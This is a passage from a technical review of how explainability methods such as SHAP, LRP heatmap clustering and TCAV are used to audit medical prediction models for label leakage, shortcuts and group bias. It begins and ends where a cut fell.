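| Change in average log odds on a partial dependence plot | 2 between "no" and "yes" | 0.3 per standard deviation |

A beeswarm plot that included the ward code would show the fault clearly, as a cluster of about 200 dots far to the right of the others. According to its documentation, SHAP's *beeswarm plot* sorts features by mean absolute value and displays only ten by default, so in a model with 50 features the ward code might not appear. Sorting by the largest absolute value, which the documentation suggests for finding rare effects, would put it above the laboratory value. A dependence plot or a partial dependence plot would also show the full step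 of 2, however rare the code is, but only if somebody chose to plot that feature.

### Leaked labels and traces of care

Some faults are so strong that any ranking puts the features responsible near the top. One such fault is label leakage, which occurs when a model's inputs contain information that comes from the outcome or was caused by it. *Label leakage unmasked* describes an extreme form in public autism-screening datasets. A questionnaire score determines the label, and the questionnaire items are also among the inputs, so a model merely reconstructs the scoring rule.

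In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* (2025), Ramadan, Liu and colleagues trained three models to predict death in hospital from diagnosis codes alone, using 422,534 admissions in the newest version of MIMIC. The AUCs were between 0.971 and 0.976, better than those of published models that used many more kinds of data. But hospitals finalise these codes only after the patient has left or died. In the boosted-tree model, a do-not-resuscitate order was the most important code and palliative care ranked fourth. In the random forest, palliative care ranked first and a do-not-resuscitate order second. These rankings come from the trees' built-in importance scores rather than SHAP.

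Models that predict an outcome during a hospital admission commonly use diagnosis codes from that same admission. Ramadan and colleagues reviewed 100 published prediction models that used MIMIC data. Of the 92 that predicted a same-admission outcome, 37 used these codes, although the database's documentation warns against it.

The same work shows a drawback of sorting features by effect size. In the logistic regression model, the codes with the highest odds ratios included cardiac arrest (220) and brain death (113), but also transient visual loss (96) and acute sinusitis (37). Few patients have such codes, so the estimates can be very uncertain; the 95% confidence interval for brain death ran from 13 to 948. An auditor who sorts this way will find rare faults mixed with chance findings and needs the confidence intervals to tell them apart.

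A code for a superficial injury to the cornea ranked 17th in importance in the boosted-tree model. The team suggested that clinicians record such minor problems when a patient is otherwise stable, so the code would reflect how staff document care. That is plausible, but the importance score has no direction, so it cannot confirm that the code lowered the predicted risk. A beeswarm plot could have shown whether it did.

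Checking whether the top features make medical sense does not reliably catch leakage. *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models* (Zhang, Xu and Smith, 2026) recommends failing a model whose explanations depend mainly on features without a plausible mechanism. Brain death would pass that check in a mortality model, even though it leaks the outcome. It is more useful to check when the information entered the record. *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* (2025) describes diagnosis codes as generally unsuitable for predictions during a stay because they have no timestamps. Clinical notes also pose a leakage problem, because mentions of comfort care reflect a decision that staff have already made. *From Sentiment to Signal* (2026) recommends repeating the analysis without the last 24 hours of each admission,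 and again without the last 48.

In Zhang, Xu and Smith's example, SHAP identified sex, age, sepsis, sedative use and potassium as the main predictors of *E. coli* infection among 52,554 intensive-care patients. Sedative use partly reflects how staff treated the patient. Sepsis could be a consequence of the infection. If so, and if it was recorded after the infection began, it would be a leaked label. The SHAP ranking alone cannot settle either point. Zhang, Xu and Smith caution that features with high SHAP values may reflect confounding or data artefacts.

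### When a prominent feature is not a fault

An audit of breast-cancer subtyping shows that a correct attribution can easily lead to doubtful criticism of a model. In *Auditing shortcut learning and misclassification in artificial intelligence-based breast cancer genomic subtyping*, Borges (2026) trained a logistic regression model on 691 patients to predict a tumour's molecular subtype, which laboratories normally determine from gene activity. The inputs were age, tumour stage, and oestrogen, progesterone and HER2 receptor status.

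Borges then changed one feature at a time for every patient and averaged the change in predicted probability. Switching HER2 from negative to positive raised the probability of the "HER2-enriched" subtype by 29 percentage points. Switching the progesterone receptor to positive lowered the probability of the "basal-like" subtype by 34 points. Age and the oestrogen receptor moved the probabilities by about one point at most. The feature ranking agreed closely with the one from ordinary SHAP values (rank correlation 0.91).

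Borges concluded that the model had learned shortcuts because it used receptor status instead of genomic signals. But the model had no genomic data, and HER2 status has a real biological link to the HER2-enriched subtype. The audit showed that the model relied on two receptors, but not that this reliance was spurious. A better test would give a model both gene activity and receptor status, and check whether it made little use of the gene data. The low figure for the oestrogen receptor should also be interpreted cautiously, since its status often agrees with that of the progesterone receptor and the model may have assigned their shared effect to one of them.

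### Ranking groups by error first

*FairLens* (Panigutti, Perotti and colleagues, 2020) starts with a model's errors and then explains them, because an explanation alone cannot show which predictions were wrong. It divides patients into groups by age, sex, ethnicity and insurance, and ranks the groups by how far the model's predictions differ from the true diagnoses. A reviewer picks a group to examine, and FairLens lists the diagnoses that the model predicts too often or too rarely for that group. It then explains the individual errors with local decision rules and counts which past diagnoses appear most often in those rules.

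The team tested this on Doctor AI, a neural network that predicts the diagnoses at a patient's next visit, using 9,662 MIMIC patients as the test set. Of the 432 groups, Black men aged 15 to 25 on Medicaid, the American public insurance for people with low incomes, had the worst score. The model predicted mood disorders too often and schizophrenia too rarely for this group, an error that could plausibly harm patients.

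However, this group contained only 16 patients, and the next three in the ranking had 34, 52 and 85. If the true rate of a diagnosis in a group is 30%, the rate in a sample of 16 has a standard error of 11 percentage points. With 432 groups, some of the smallest will have extreme scores by chance. The ranking is more useful for choosing what to study next than for concluding that the model is biased.

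The explanation for the mood disorders was also weak. The three most common reasons were the absence of a rare spinal cord disease, past suicidal thoughts, and having given birth to a single live baby. Only the suicidal thoughts offer an obvious lead to investigate. Almost everyone lacks the spinal disease, so its absence distinguishes few patients. A record of childbirth makes no sense for young men, so either the explanation covered a wider group or the rules were unreliable.

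SHAP values can also help to explain differences between groups. Since each patient's values add up to the difference between that patient's output and the overall average, the gap in average output between groups A and B divides exactly among the features:

E[*f* | A] − E[*f* | B] = Σⱼ (E[φⱼ | A] − E[φⱼ | B])

Comparing average SHAP values between patient groups shows how much each feature contributes to the difference in their predictions. If the average log odds are 0.5 lower in group A, for instance, 0.4 of that might come from the number of previous hospital visits. A clinician could then consider whether group A is healthier or has less access to care. The comparison works even if group membership is not one of the model's inputs, but both groups need the same reference patients. If every patient at one hospital carries the same tag, a SHAP analysis that uses only that hospital's patients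 gives the tag a value of zero, however strongly the model relies on it.

Group summaries need repeating after developers change a model to reduce bias. Anderson and Visweswaran (2025), in *The Effect of Enforcing Fairness on Reshaping Explanations in Machine Learning Models*, retrained clinical models so that their error rates would be similar for Black patients and others. This could substantially reorder the SHAP rankings, sometimes in different ways for the two groups. Accuracy also needs checking, because one neural network for urinary infections in young children detected 53% of infections before retraining and about 1% after it.

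### An impossibility theorem

The cases so far rest on the assumption that a SHAP value shows whether the model relies on a feature. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this assumption can fail completely for one patient's prediction. Their theorem has three main premises.

The attribution method has to be complete, which means that a patient's attributions add up to the difference between that patient's output and the average:

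Σⱼ φⱼ = *f*(*x*) − E[*f*(*X*)]

The method also has to be linear. If the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature must have the same attribution it would have if its function were the whole model. SHAP and integrated gradients both meet these two conditions. Integrated gradients adds up the model's slopes along a path from a reference input to the real one.

The last premise is that, for any behaviour near the patient, the class of possible models includes some that behave that way nearby and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy this. The theorem also requires that the feature can vary continuously around the patient's value and that some of the reference data lie outside this neighbourhood.

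Now suppose an auditor sees only the patient's attributions and has to decide whether small changes in a feature affect the output. Sensitivity is the chance of raising an alarm when they do, and specificity is the chance of raising none when they do not. In the worst case over all models in the class, the theorem gives

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip also achieves this, with 50% for both. For any local behaviour and any attribution, the proof constructs a model that has both.

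SHAP compares a patient with everybody else, but the auditor wants to know what would happen if this patient's value changed a little. Two small models show the difference. Suppose a laboratory value *x* is spread evenly between −1 and 1, and a patient's value is 0. The first model outputs 2*x*. Its output at 0 equals its average output, so the patient's SHAP value is 0, although raising *x* by 0.2 would raise the output by 0.4. The second model outputs 0 when *x* is between −0.2 and 0.2, and its output falls by 3.125 per unit on either side, which makes its average output −1. The patient's SHAP value is therefore 1, although small changes in *x* would not affect the output.

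A zero attribution therefore does not show that the model ignores a spurious feature, such as the X-ray watermark in Bilodeau and colleagues' example, and a large one does not prove that the model relies on it locally. They also tested neural networks trained on five tabular and three image datasets, none of them clinical records. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods, such as taking the slope of the output at the input's own values, sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but nobody could have known in advance where they would succeed.

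The theorem does not rule out several uses of SHAP. If the model is linear, the attributions recover its behaviour exactly. The theorem as stated also does not cover yes/no features, such as the ward code, because they cannot vary continuously. Most importantly for global explanations, the theorem concerns attributions for a single patient. In the first small model, one SHAP value of 0 is misleading, but a dependence plot of all the patients would show a straight line with a slope of 2.

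### Testing the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model repeatedly on altered inputs. To test whether a feature matters, an auditor changes it by random amounts within a range δ and raises an alarm if the output ever changes by more than ε. If the output can change by at most *L* per unit of the feature, *n* runs give perfect specificity and

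sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε/(*L*δ))ⁿ

With *L* = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five runs give a sensitivity of 92%. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that have to change together. The team calculated that more than 90% sensitivity takes roughly 20,000 runs for ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark.

Testing a yes/no feature in a patient record takes much less computation because it needs only two runs per patient. Switching the ward code on would raise the log odds by 2 even for the 98% of patients who do not have it, so the code's rarity would not matter. Borges's audit was essentially a test of this kind. Somebody has to name the feature before it can be tested, so a sensible audit might use SHAP plots to pick suspect features and then test them directly.

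### Correlated features and proxies

Both SHAP and direct tests have trouble with features that occur together. In the inhaler example from the previous section, every patient with asthma has an inhaler and nobody else does. Suppose the model gives the inhaler a score of −0.6 and ignores asthma. Interventional SHAP correctly gives asthma a value of zero. Observational SHAP divides the effect equally between the two, because either feature reveals the other. An audit of which features the model relies on needs the interventional version, because the observational version describes the information available in the data.

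That version has its own weakness, because it runs the model on patients with asthma but no inhaler, who do not exist. The training data does not determine what the model does with them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues built a model with two features whose data points all lie on a ring. The output clearly depends on the first feature, but they chose the outputs away from the ring so that this feature's SHAP value is zero at every data point. Even a full beeswarm plot would not show this dependence. Other researchers have used the same weakness to make an unfair model look fair.

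The team also found a simple remedy: shuffle every column of the data separately before computing the SHAP values. They proved that if a feature's mean absolute SHAP value is then small, removing the feature has little effect on the model's predictions. The proof also covers KernelSHAP, the most common way of approximating SHAP values, even when the approximation is inaccurate. This does not contradict the impossibility theorem, because it uses attributions from many points instead of one. But the guarantee concerns average effects. In the linear example, shuffling leaves the ward code's mean at 0.078, although the code has a large effect on the predictions for 2% of patients. A large value after shuffling can also come entirely from combinations of feature values that never occur.

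When several features carry the same information, an auditor can add up their SHAP values for each patient before averaging, as *Explanation of Machine Learning Models Using Shapley Additive Explanation* recommends for similar features. The combined SHAP values are the same for all three versions of the inhaler model in the previous section, so the auditor would see the wrong-way effect in each. Someone still has to recognise which features belong together, and a proxy such as a postcode may not look related to race or income.

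### Explanations that fit some patients better

An explanation can also have lower fidelity for one group of patients than for another, meaning that it reproduces the model's outputs less closely. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compared fidelity between groups in four datasets, including one of 21,139 intensive-care patients. One explanation was a small decision tree that imitated a logistic regression model of deaths in intensive care. The tree's AUC for reproducing the model's predictions differed by 8.1 percentage points between men and women, while the model's AUC for predicting deaths differed by 3.6 points.

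LIME, which fits a simple linear model around each patient, had smaller gaps of 1.7 to 3.0 points on the same data. The largest gaps were outside medicine. In law-school records, LIME's accuracy for the worst-served racial group was 21 points below the overall average. The group with the worst explanations was not always the smallest, so checking only minority groups could miss the problem.

SHAP had no gap when it used every feature, because completeness guarantees that its values add up to the model's output for every patient. Qureshi, Noor and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Explainability in action*, using four healthcare datasets, that SHAP reproduced a random forest's scores exactly, while LIME was less faithful. This kind of fidelity is limited, since SHAP values also add up exactly for the two small models above. Balagopalan and colleagues found that gaps between men and women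 appeared for SHAP too when explanations included only the top few features.

Differences between the groups' data seem to be part of the cause. When Balagopalan's team kept only ten intensive-care features that revealed little about a patient's sex, the gaps in accuracy fell to 0.6 points or less, although gaps in AUC of up to 6.6 points remained for the decision trees. Training the explanations on equal numbers from each group narrowed the gap in some cases and widened it in others. An auditor who relies on a simplified explanation therefore needs to measure its fidelity separately for each group.

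## Averaging and clustering heatmaps across many images

Pixels have no fixed meaning, unlike the columns of a patient record, so averaging their attributions over thousands of X-rays reveals little about what a model has learned. Researchers who audit image models usually start with heatmaps, which show the parts of an image that an attribution method scores highly, and look for ways to combine them.

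Several of the methods below use layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to make the heatmaps. LRP takes the model's output for one class and passes it backwards through the network, layer by layer, giving each neuron a share that reflects its contribution. The total stays the same at every layer, so the relevance *R* of all the pixels adds up to the output:

Σ *R*ᵢ = *f*(*x*)

Like other local explanations, a single heatmap is weak evidence about a model, and even a handful can easily miss a rare artefact. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that inspecting individual heatmaps cannot establish that a model consistently avoids a shortcut. Joseph Janizek, who audited COVID-19 models, told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that "problems only become clear once you look at many images".

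### A pneumonia model that could recognise the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) gave an early warning in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network in Indiana. Pneumonia was far more common at Mount Sinai (34.2% of X-rays) than at the NIH (1.2%) or in Indiana (1.0%).

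A neural network trained on the NIH and Mount Sinai images had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those two sources, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. Its AUC was also much lower within each source, at 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for the NIH. The combined AUC was higher because most of the patient pairs it compared were a pneumonia patient from Mount Sinai and a patient without pneumonia from the NIH. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

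The team then trained a separate network to identify the hospital, and it was right for 99.95% of NIH and 99.98% of Mount Sinai test images. They used heatmaps to find out how. They divided each X-ray into 49 regions and checked which ones were enough alone to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty. In a sample of 100 NIH X-rays, an average of 35.7 regions met this threshold. The averaged heatmap was strongest in the corners, and individual heatmaps highlighted a metal token that technicians place there to mark left or right. Covering the token would not have solved the problem, because most of the other regions could also be used to identify the hospital.

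These heatmaps explain the network that identified hospitals, so they show what the images contain, not what the pneumonia model relied on. The evidence for reliance came from an experiment in which the team built training sets of 20,000 patients, always with 5% pneumonia overall, and varied how the cases were divided between the two hospitals. With equal rates, the AUC was 0.739 at the training hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When Mount Sinai had 9.9% pneumonia and the NIH 0.1%, the AUC rose to 0.899 at the training hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because the images included only 39 pneumonia cases, but the gain at the training hospitals is hard to explain unless the model used the hospital as a shortcut.

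Training at one hospital would not necessarily prevent this. A network could also distinguish Mount Sinai's portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy, and the wards had more pneumonia. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency images were stored with inverted colours. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images themselves.

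### Shortcuts in COVID-19 models

In 2020, several groups reported neural networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many took their positive images from one source and their negative images from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the label perfectly. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) reproduced this set-up with 408 positive images, mostly from the figures of scientific publications, and negative images from the NIH.

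The models did well on new images from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from Valencia, Spain. Models trained on the Valencia images had a similar loss when tested on images from the first sources, even though the positive and negative Valencia images came from the same region.

The external test revealed a problem, and the heatmaps pointed to possible causes. They sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also left and right markers, arrows, the edges of the image and the diaphragm. The team tested the effects of the markers and the shoulders by editing X-rays. Swapping the markers of a positive and a negative image lowered the log odds of COVID-19 by 5.63 for the positive image and raised them by 13.85 for the negative one, a roughly million-fold increase in the odds. Moving the shoulders in a negative image to the top corners, where they tended to be in positive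 images, raised the log odds by 6.57. The team also made each kind of edit with 1,000 random patches of the same size, and at most four had as large an effect. The edits confirm that the models used the markers and the shoulders, but these figures come from individual images, so they don't show how often this changed a diagnosis.

DeGrave and colleagues also warn that an external test can miss a shortcut that works at both the training and test hospitals. Their networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam (front to back or back to front) at new hospitals too. If either is associated with COVID-19 at both hospitals, a model that relies on it will pass the external test. Heatmaps can help reveal the shortcut even when the model passes this test.

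### Averaging relevance inside an artefact

If auditors already suspect an artefact and can outline it in every image, they can measure how much of the heatmap falls on it. Pfau, Young and colleagues (2019), in *Global Saliency*, did this with the ink that doctors draw on skin to mark a biopsy site. For an image *X*, let *A*(*X*) be the set of inked pixels and *g*ᵢⱼ the heatmap's value at pixel (*i*, *j*). The average relevance of the ink is

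*m*(*X*) = (1/|*A*(*X*)|) Σ *g*ᵢⱼ, summed over the pixels in *A*(*X*)

Averaging *m* over all the images of a class gives the class's global saliency. Suppose the values in a heatmap add up to 0.8, made up of 0.2 on ink that covers 2,000 of the 50,000 pixels and 0.6 on the rest of the image. The ink then averages 0.0001 per pixel, eight times the average for the rest.

The team used 12,563 photographs of skin lesions and trained a separate network to outline the ink in them. Ink appeared in 48% to 76% of images, depending on the diagnosis, with the lowest share for ordinary moles and the highest for actinic keratosis, a precancerous patch of sun-damaged skin. They trained one model on these images, another on a selection in which 66% of the images for each diagnosis had ink, and a third on inked images only. If global saliency detects the bias, saliency should differ more between diagnoses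 in the first model than in the others.

Balancing the ink reduced the variance between diagnoses from 0.007 to 0.003, but this is weak evidence of an effect because the change was not statistically significant (*P* = 0.33). In the first model, ink had the most relevance for melanoma, although it appeared in only 58% of melanoma images. Pfau and colleagues suggest that ink resembles dark skin pigment, but they did not test this.

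The team got clearer results from a direct test, in which they removed the lesion by replacing everything except the ink with a uniform colour. The first model kept its original diagnosis for 52% of these images. The balanced model changed its answer to "other" for 79% of them, which is a better response when there is no lesion. The two models had similar overall accuracy (AUC 0.757 and 0.746), so ordinary testing would not have revealed the difference.

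### Clustering heatmaps

Clustering needs no outline of the artefact and no prior suspicion. It sorts the images of one class by what the model found relevant in each. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, introduced a method for this called spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which works as follows:

1. Compute an LRP heatmap for every image in the class.
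2. Shrink each heatmap to a coarse grid by adding up the relevance in each square.
3. Link each heatmap to the ones most similar to it, which produces a network of images.
4. Use spectral clustering to find groups with many links inside them and few between them. A jump in the sequence of eigenvalues, numbers that describe how the network is connected, suggests how many groups there are.
5. Have a person look at the images in each group.

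*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* illustrates this with handwritten digits. Half of the zeros were red and all other digits were white. SpRAy separated the zeros into two clear groups, one that the model recognised by colour and one that it recognised by shape.

In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019), Anders, Weber and colleagues drew a two-dimensional map of the images in larger datasets from the intermediate coordinates that spectral clustering computes. A reviewer can then see small groups that lie apart from the rest.

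SpRAy compares heatmaps without using the underlying images. Two heatmaps can have the same bright spot in the centre even though one image shows a mole there and the other a plaster. Mikołajczyk, Grochowski and Kwasigroch (2020), in *Global explanations for discovering bias in data*, tried to correct this with a method called GEBI. They compressed every image to 10 numbers and its heatmap to 20, joined the two lists for each image, and clustered the results.

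Clustering the heatmaps of a model that classified skin lesions as benign or malignant produced four clusters. One grouped dark lesions with clear borders, and another grouped heavily textured lesions. A third contained mostly images with black frames, which some skin microscopes produce. The fourth contained mostly pale lesions, often with a ruler in the image.

The team then added a frame, and separately a ruler, to every image in a random sample of lesions and recorded how the model's score changed. For comparison, they did the same with a red circle, which never occurs in the datasets.

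| Added object | Average change, benign lesions | Average change, malignant lesions | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black frame | 32.0 points | 30.8 points | 63.7 points |
| Ruler | 1.2 points | 2.2 points | 22.0 points |
| Red circle | 1.5 points | 2.3 points | 15.5 points |

Adding the frame raised the number of benign lesions that the model classified as malignant from 31 to 228 out of 884. The ruler had no more effect on average than the red circle, although it had looked just as suspicious in the clusters. One reason may be that GEBI also clusters the images themselves, so it can group images because they look alike even if what they share does not affect the model's predictions. The comparison is not entirely fair, since the frame covers far more of the image than a thin circle does, but a shift of 32 points is hard to dismiss.

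### Clustering relevance inside the network

Clustering heatmaps is a difficult way to find artefacts whose position varies between images. Software often compares two heatmaps by cosine similarity, which multiplies them square by square and sums the products. If a ruler is at the top of one image and on the left of another, the bright areas do not overlap and the similarity is close to zero, even though the model relied on the same object in both. Using a coarser grid helps only if the object's position varies slightly.

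The network's neurons are grouped into channels, and each channel detects one pattern anywhere in the image. LRP assigns relevance to these neurons as it works back to the pixels. Keeping only each channel's highest relevance, without its position, reduces every image to a short list of numbers. Suppose one channel responds to fine parallel lines and another to the border of a lesion. Both ruler images might then have the list (0.7, 0.2) and would fall into the same cluster wherever the ruler was.

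Stacking these lists produces a table with a row for each image and a column for each channel, and methods differ in how they use it:

- **Latent SpRAy** clusters the rows, which groups images that the model handled in a similar way.
- **Prototypical Concept-based eXplanations (PCX)** also groups the rows, but fits a set of overlapping bell-shaped distributions to them. The centre of each is a prototype, a typical way of reaching the diagnosis. A reviewer can see which channels matter for each prototype and what share of patients it covers.
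- **Neuron clustering** compares the columns, to find channels that the model uses differently from the rest.

A related method, DORA, groups neurons by generating artificial images that strongly activate each neuron and measuring how much the other neurons respond to them. It doesn't use relevance or patient images. Neurons with similar responses lie close together on the resulting map, and isolated neurons are candidates for inspection.

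### Four medical datasets with known artefacts

Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, compared these methods on artefacts that they already knew about. Some occur naturally in the data, and the team planted others in one class of each dataset:

| Dataset | Size | Natural artefacts | Planted artefact |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC2019, skin lesions | 25,331 images | Rulers, plasters, skin markings, reflections | Black microscope circle in 20% of melanomas |
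| HyperKvasir, images from inside the gut | 10,662 images | Insertion tubes | Timestamp in 10% of images with disease |
| CheXpert, chest X-rays | 28,878 images | Pacemakers | Extra brightness in 10% of images with an enlarged heart |
| PTB-XL, heart traces (ECGs) | 21,837 recordings | None studied | Constant signal in the first second of one lead, in 50% of recordings with a thickened left ventricle |

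To check that the models had learned the planted shortcuts, the team added each artefact to all the test cases. One skin model's accuracy fell from 87% to 28%, and a gut model's fell from 97% to 60%. The ECG model's accuracy fell only from 96% to 94%, because the artefact affected just one of 23 possible diagnoses. But the model now wrongly diagnosed a thickened left ventricle in 43% of the patients without one, up from almost none.

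Ordinary SpRAy, applied to the pixels, found the microscope circle, which always surrounds the lesion in the same way. It missed the ruler. When the team marked the ruler images on the map of heatmaps, they were scattered all over it. In latent SpRAy the same images formed a cluster. The results inside the networks were as follows:

| Artefact | Latent SpRAy | Neuron clustering | PCX |
|---|---|---|---|
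| Ruler | Separate cluster | Isolated neurons, also with DORA | Not reported |
| Microscope circle | Separate clusters | Large isolated group | Own prototype |
| Brightness | Separate cluster | Not found | Own prototype |
| ECG signal | Cluster, but not an outlier | Isolated neurons | Own prototype, 50% of patients |
| Timestamp | Separate cluster | Group, but not clearly isolated | Own prototype |
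| Insertion tube | Cluster, but not an outlier | Group, but not clearly isolated | Own prototype |
| Pacemaker | Separate cluster | Isolated neurons | No clear prototype |

Identifying a channel that a model uses does not always reveal what the channel detects. PCX identified channels that the model used for the brightened X-rays, but when the researchers looked at the images these channels responded to most, they could not easily tell that brightness was the common factor.

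PCX also failed on another type of network, a vision transformer. It separated the HyperKvasir patients by clinically valid features and apparently produced no separate prototype for the planted artefact, even though adding timestamps cut the model's accuracy from 93% to 42%.

Pahde and colleagues conclude that at least one method detected every artefact they considered. This is encouraging, but they knew what to look for and could choose the most revealing view afterwards. An auditor with an unfamiliar model has the harder task of recognising the artefact without being told about it, which is what blinded user studies test.

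### When the shortcut is the normal behaviour

Many of these searches look for outliers, on the assumption that a model uses a shortcut for only a few patients. This assumption failed in the ECG experiment. Half of the affected class carried the planted signal, so latent SpRAy placed those recordings in a large, coherent group near the middle of the map, where nothing marked them as unusual. PCX did better because it describes both common and rare ways of reaching a diagnosis. Its prototype for the artefact covered 50% of the test patients, which exactly matched the planted share.

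The problem would be worse for the COVID-19 models. If every positive image comes from one source, all of them may carry the same shortcut, leaving no unaffected images in that class for clustering to separate from the rest. Clustering positive and negative images together might not help, because Pahde and colleagues caution that the clusters may then just reproduce the diagnoses. Reviewers therefore need to examine the largest clusters as carefully as the isolated ones.

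### Signals that cover the whole image

A heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced a model's output, so it is poorly suited to features with no specific location, such as overall brightness. Suppose a scanner's slight extra brightness adds 0.5 to the output. If LRP spreads this evenly over a 512 by 512 pixel image, each pixel receives about 0.000002, and no spot stands out. If the relevance is concentrated on the lungs instead, the heatmap looks medically correct even though the model is responding to the lungs' brightness rather than to disease.

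Such signals occur in public data. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tested COVID-19 datasets with networks that were each designed to detect one kind of shortcut. In COVIDx, a collection assembled by computer scientists, positive and negative X-rays differed in sharpness and contrast. Three datasets curated by medical professionals showed no such differences. These tests find shortcuts in the data, but a given model may not have learned to use them.

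Covering part of an image is a way to test a model without having to see the signal. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) trained models to detect five conditions using 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish dataset. They trained some models on full images, some on only the lungs, and some on everything except the lungs. They removed the lungs either along their outline or with a rectangle, which also hides the lungs' shape and much of the heart.

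Models trained and tested on images with the rectangle around the lungs removed reached an AUC of at least 0.74 for every condition. A simple model that used only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam scored between 0.60 and 0.77, depending on the condition. Models trained on full images performed better on images with the lungs removed than on images with everything else removed. When given only the precisely outlined lungs, they performed close to chance, or worse, for three of the five conditions.

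Some of this could have an innocent explanation, since an enlarged heart is visible outside the lungs, fluid can collect at their edges, and a model may respond oddly to images with large black areas. To check whether the remaining image held usable medical evidence, the team showed masked X-rays to a radiology resident with five years' experience. In the images without lungs, the resident found 2 of 35 instances of the conditions, one of them an enlarged heart still in view. The test used only one reader and a small sample, but the gap between the reader and the models is large.

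The signals outside the lungs were also of little use on an American dataset. When tested on full images from that dataset, models trained without the rectangle had AUCs between 0.52 and 0.58 for the five conditions, compared with 0.56 to 0.72 for models trained on full images. The models trained on full images also did much worse than they had on the Spanish data.

SHAP heatmaps explained only part of this. For enlarged hearts, they highlighted the heart and also pacemakers, which a clinician can recognise as a plausible shortcut. In images without lungs, they highlighted areas near the edge for no apparent reason. Sourget and colleagues add that such heatmaps may fail to show noise from a particular scanner at all.

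The same team found a different problem in 1,345 photographs of the back of the eye. Doctors diagnose glaucoma partly by comparing the size of the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, with the size of the hollow in its centre. A model given only the disc had an AUC of 0.78, while one given everything else had an AUC of 0.58. When the researchers slightly enlarged the visible area in glaucoma images only, the first model's AUC rose to 1.0. It was responding to the size of the visible area, and the size of the disc alone is not a sign of glaucoma. A heatmap centred on the disc would have looked correct, and averaging thousands of them would not have revealed the problem.

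### Deciding what a cluster means

None of these methods shows whether a cluster is a fault. Pahde and colleagues stress that outliers may reflect clinically valid reasoning that a model rarely needs, such as recognising an uncommon form of a disease. For example, they listed a group of neurons in the skin model that responded to a bluish tint among the artefacts. A tint can come from the camera or the lighting, but a blue-white haze over a lesion is also a recognised sign of melanoma. Someone who knows both skin disease and skin photography would have to look at the images to decide which of these the neurons detect.

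Software can reduce this work by ranking clusters by how clearly they separate from the rest, as Anders and colleagues do. Once a reviewer has confirmed an artefact in a few images, software can also rank the remaining images by how likely they are to contain it, using a concept activation vector (CAV), a direction in the network's activations that represents the artefact. Pahde and colleagues used this method to find rulers and pacemakers that earlier annotators had missed. The reviewer still has to check each class separately, which for the skin dataset means eight sets of clusters per model.

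## Testing whether a model uses a concept that clinicians name

In testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), a person names a concept, such as a ruler, and supplies examples of it, whereas clustering leaves a person to work out what a group of images has in common. TCAV then returns a number for how the model responds to that concept across a whole class. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues designed the method for people with little or no expertise in machine learning (*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, 2017). The concept can be anything that examples can illustrate, even if it was never an input feature or a label.

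### From examples to a score

To test whether a skin-cancer model uses rulers, an auditor takes these steps:

1. Collect images that show a ruler, and random images for comparison. Kim and colleagues sometimes needed only 30 images of a concept.
2. Run both sets through the model and record the activations in one layer, which gives a list of numbers for each image.
3. Train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of lists apart. Its weights, one per activation, form the concept activation vector (CAV), which points from the images without rulers towards those with them.
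4. For each melanoma image, calculate how the model's melanoma score would change if the activations moved slightly along the CAV.

The result of the last step is a directional derivative. If *a* stands for the image's activations, *v* for the CAV scaled to length 1, and *h* for the part of the network that turns this layer's activations into a melanoma score, then

*S*(*x*) = lim (ε → 0) [*h*(*a* + ε*v*) − *h*(*a*)] / ε = ∇*h*(*a*) · *v*

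The TCAV score is the share of the class's images with a positive *S*(*x*). If 150 of 200 melanoma images have a positive derivative for "ruler", the score is 150/200 = 0.75.

This means that a small step in the ruler direction would raise the melanoma score for three-quarters of the melanoma images. It does not mean that rulers account for 75% of the diagnosis, or that any of the 200 images contains a ruler. The score also ignores the size of the derivatives, so very different models can share it:

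| Derivative in 150 images | Derivative in the other 50 | TCAV score | Average derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.001 | −0.001 | 0.75 | +0.0005 |
| +2 | −0.001 | 0.75 | +1.5 |
| +0.001 | −2 | 0.75 | −0.5 |

The first model barely responds to the ruler direction, the second responds strongly, and in the third, the direction lowers the melanoma score on average. An auditor can tell the three models apart by reporting the average derivative alongside the TCAV score.

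The classifier's accuracy shows whether the layer encodes rulers, and the derivative is meant to measure how much the model relies on them. The derivative is an imperfect measure because it describes the effect of a tiny step through activation space, whereas a real ruler beside a mole changes the activations by a large amount.

### Ruling out chance

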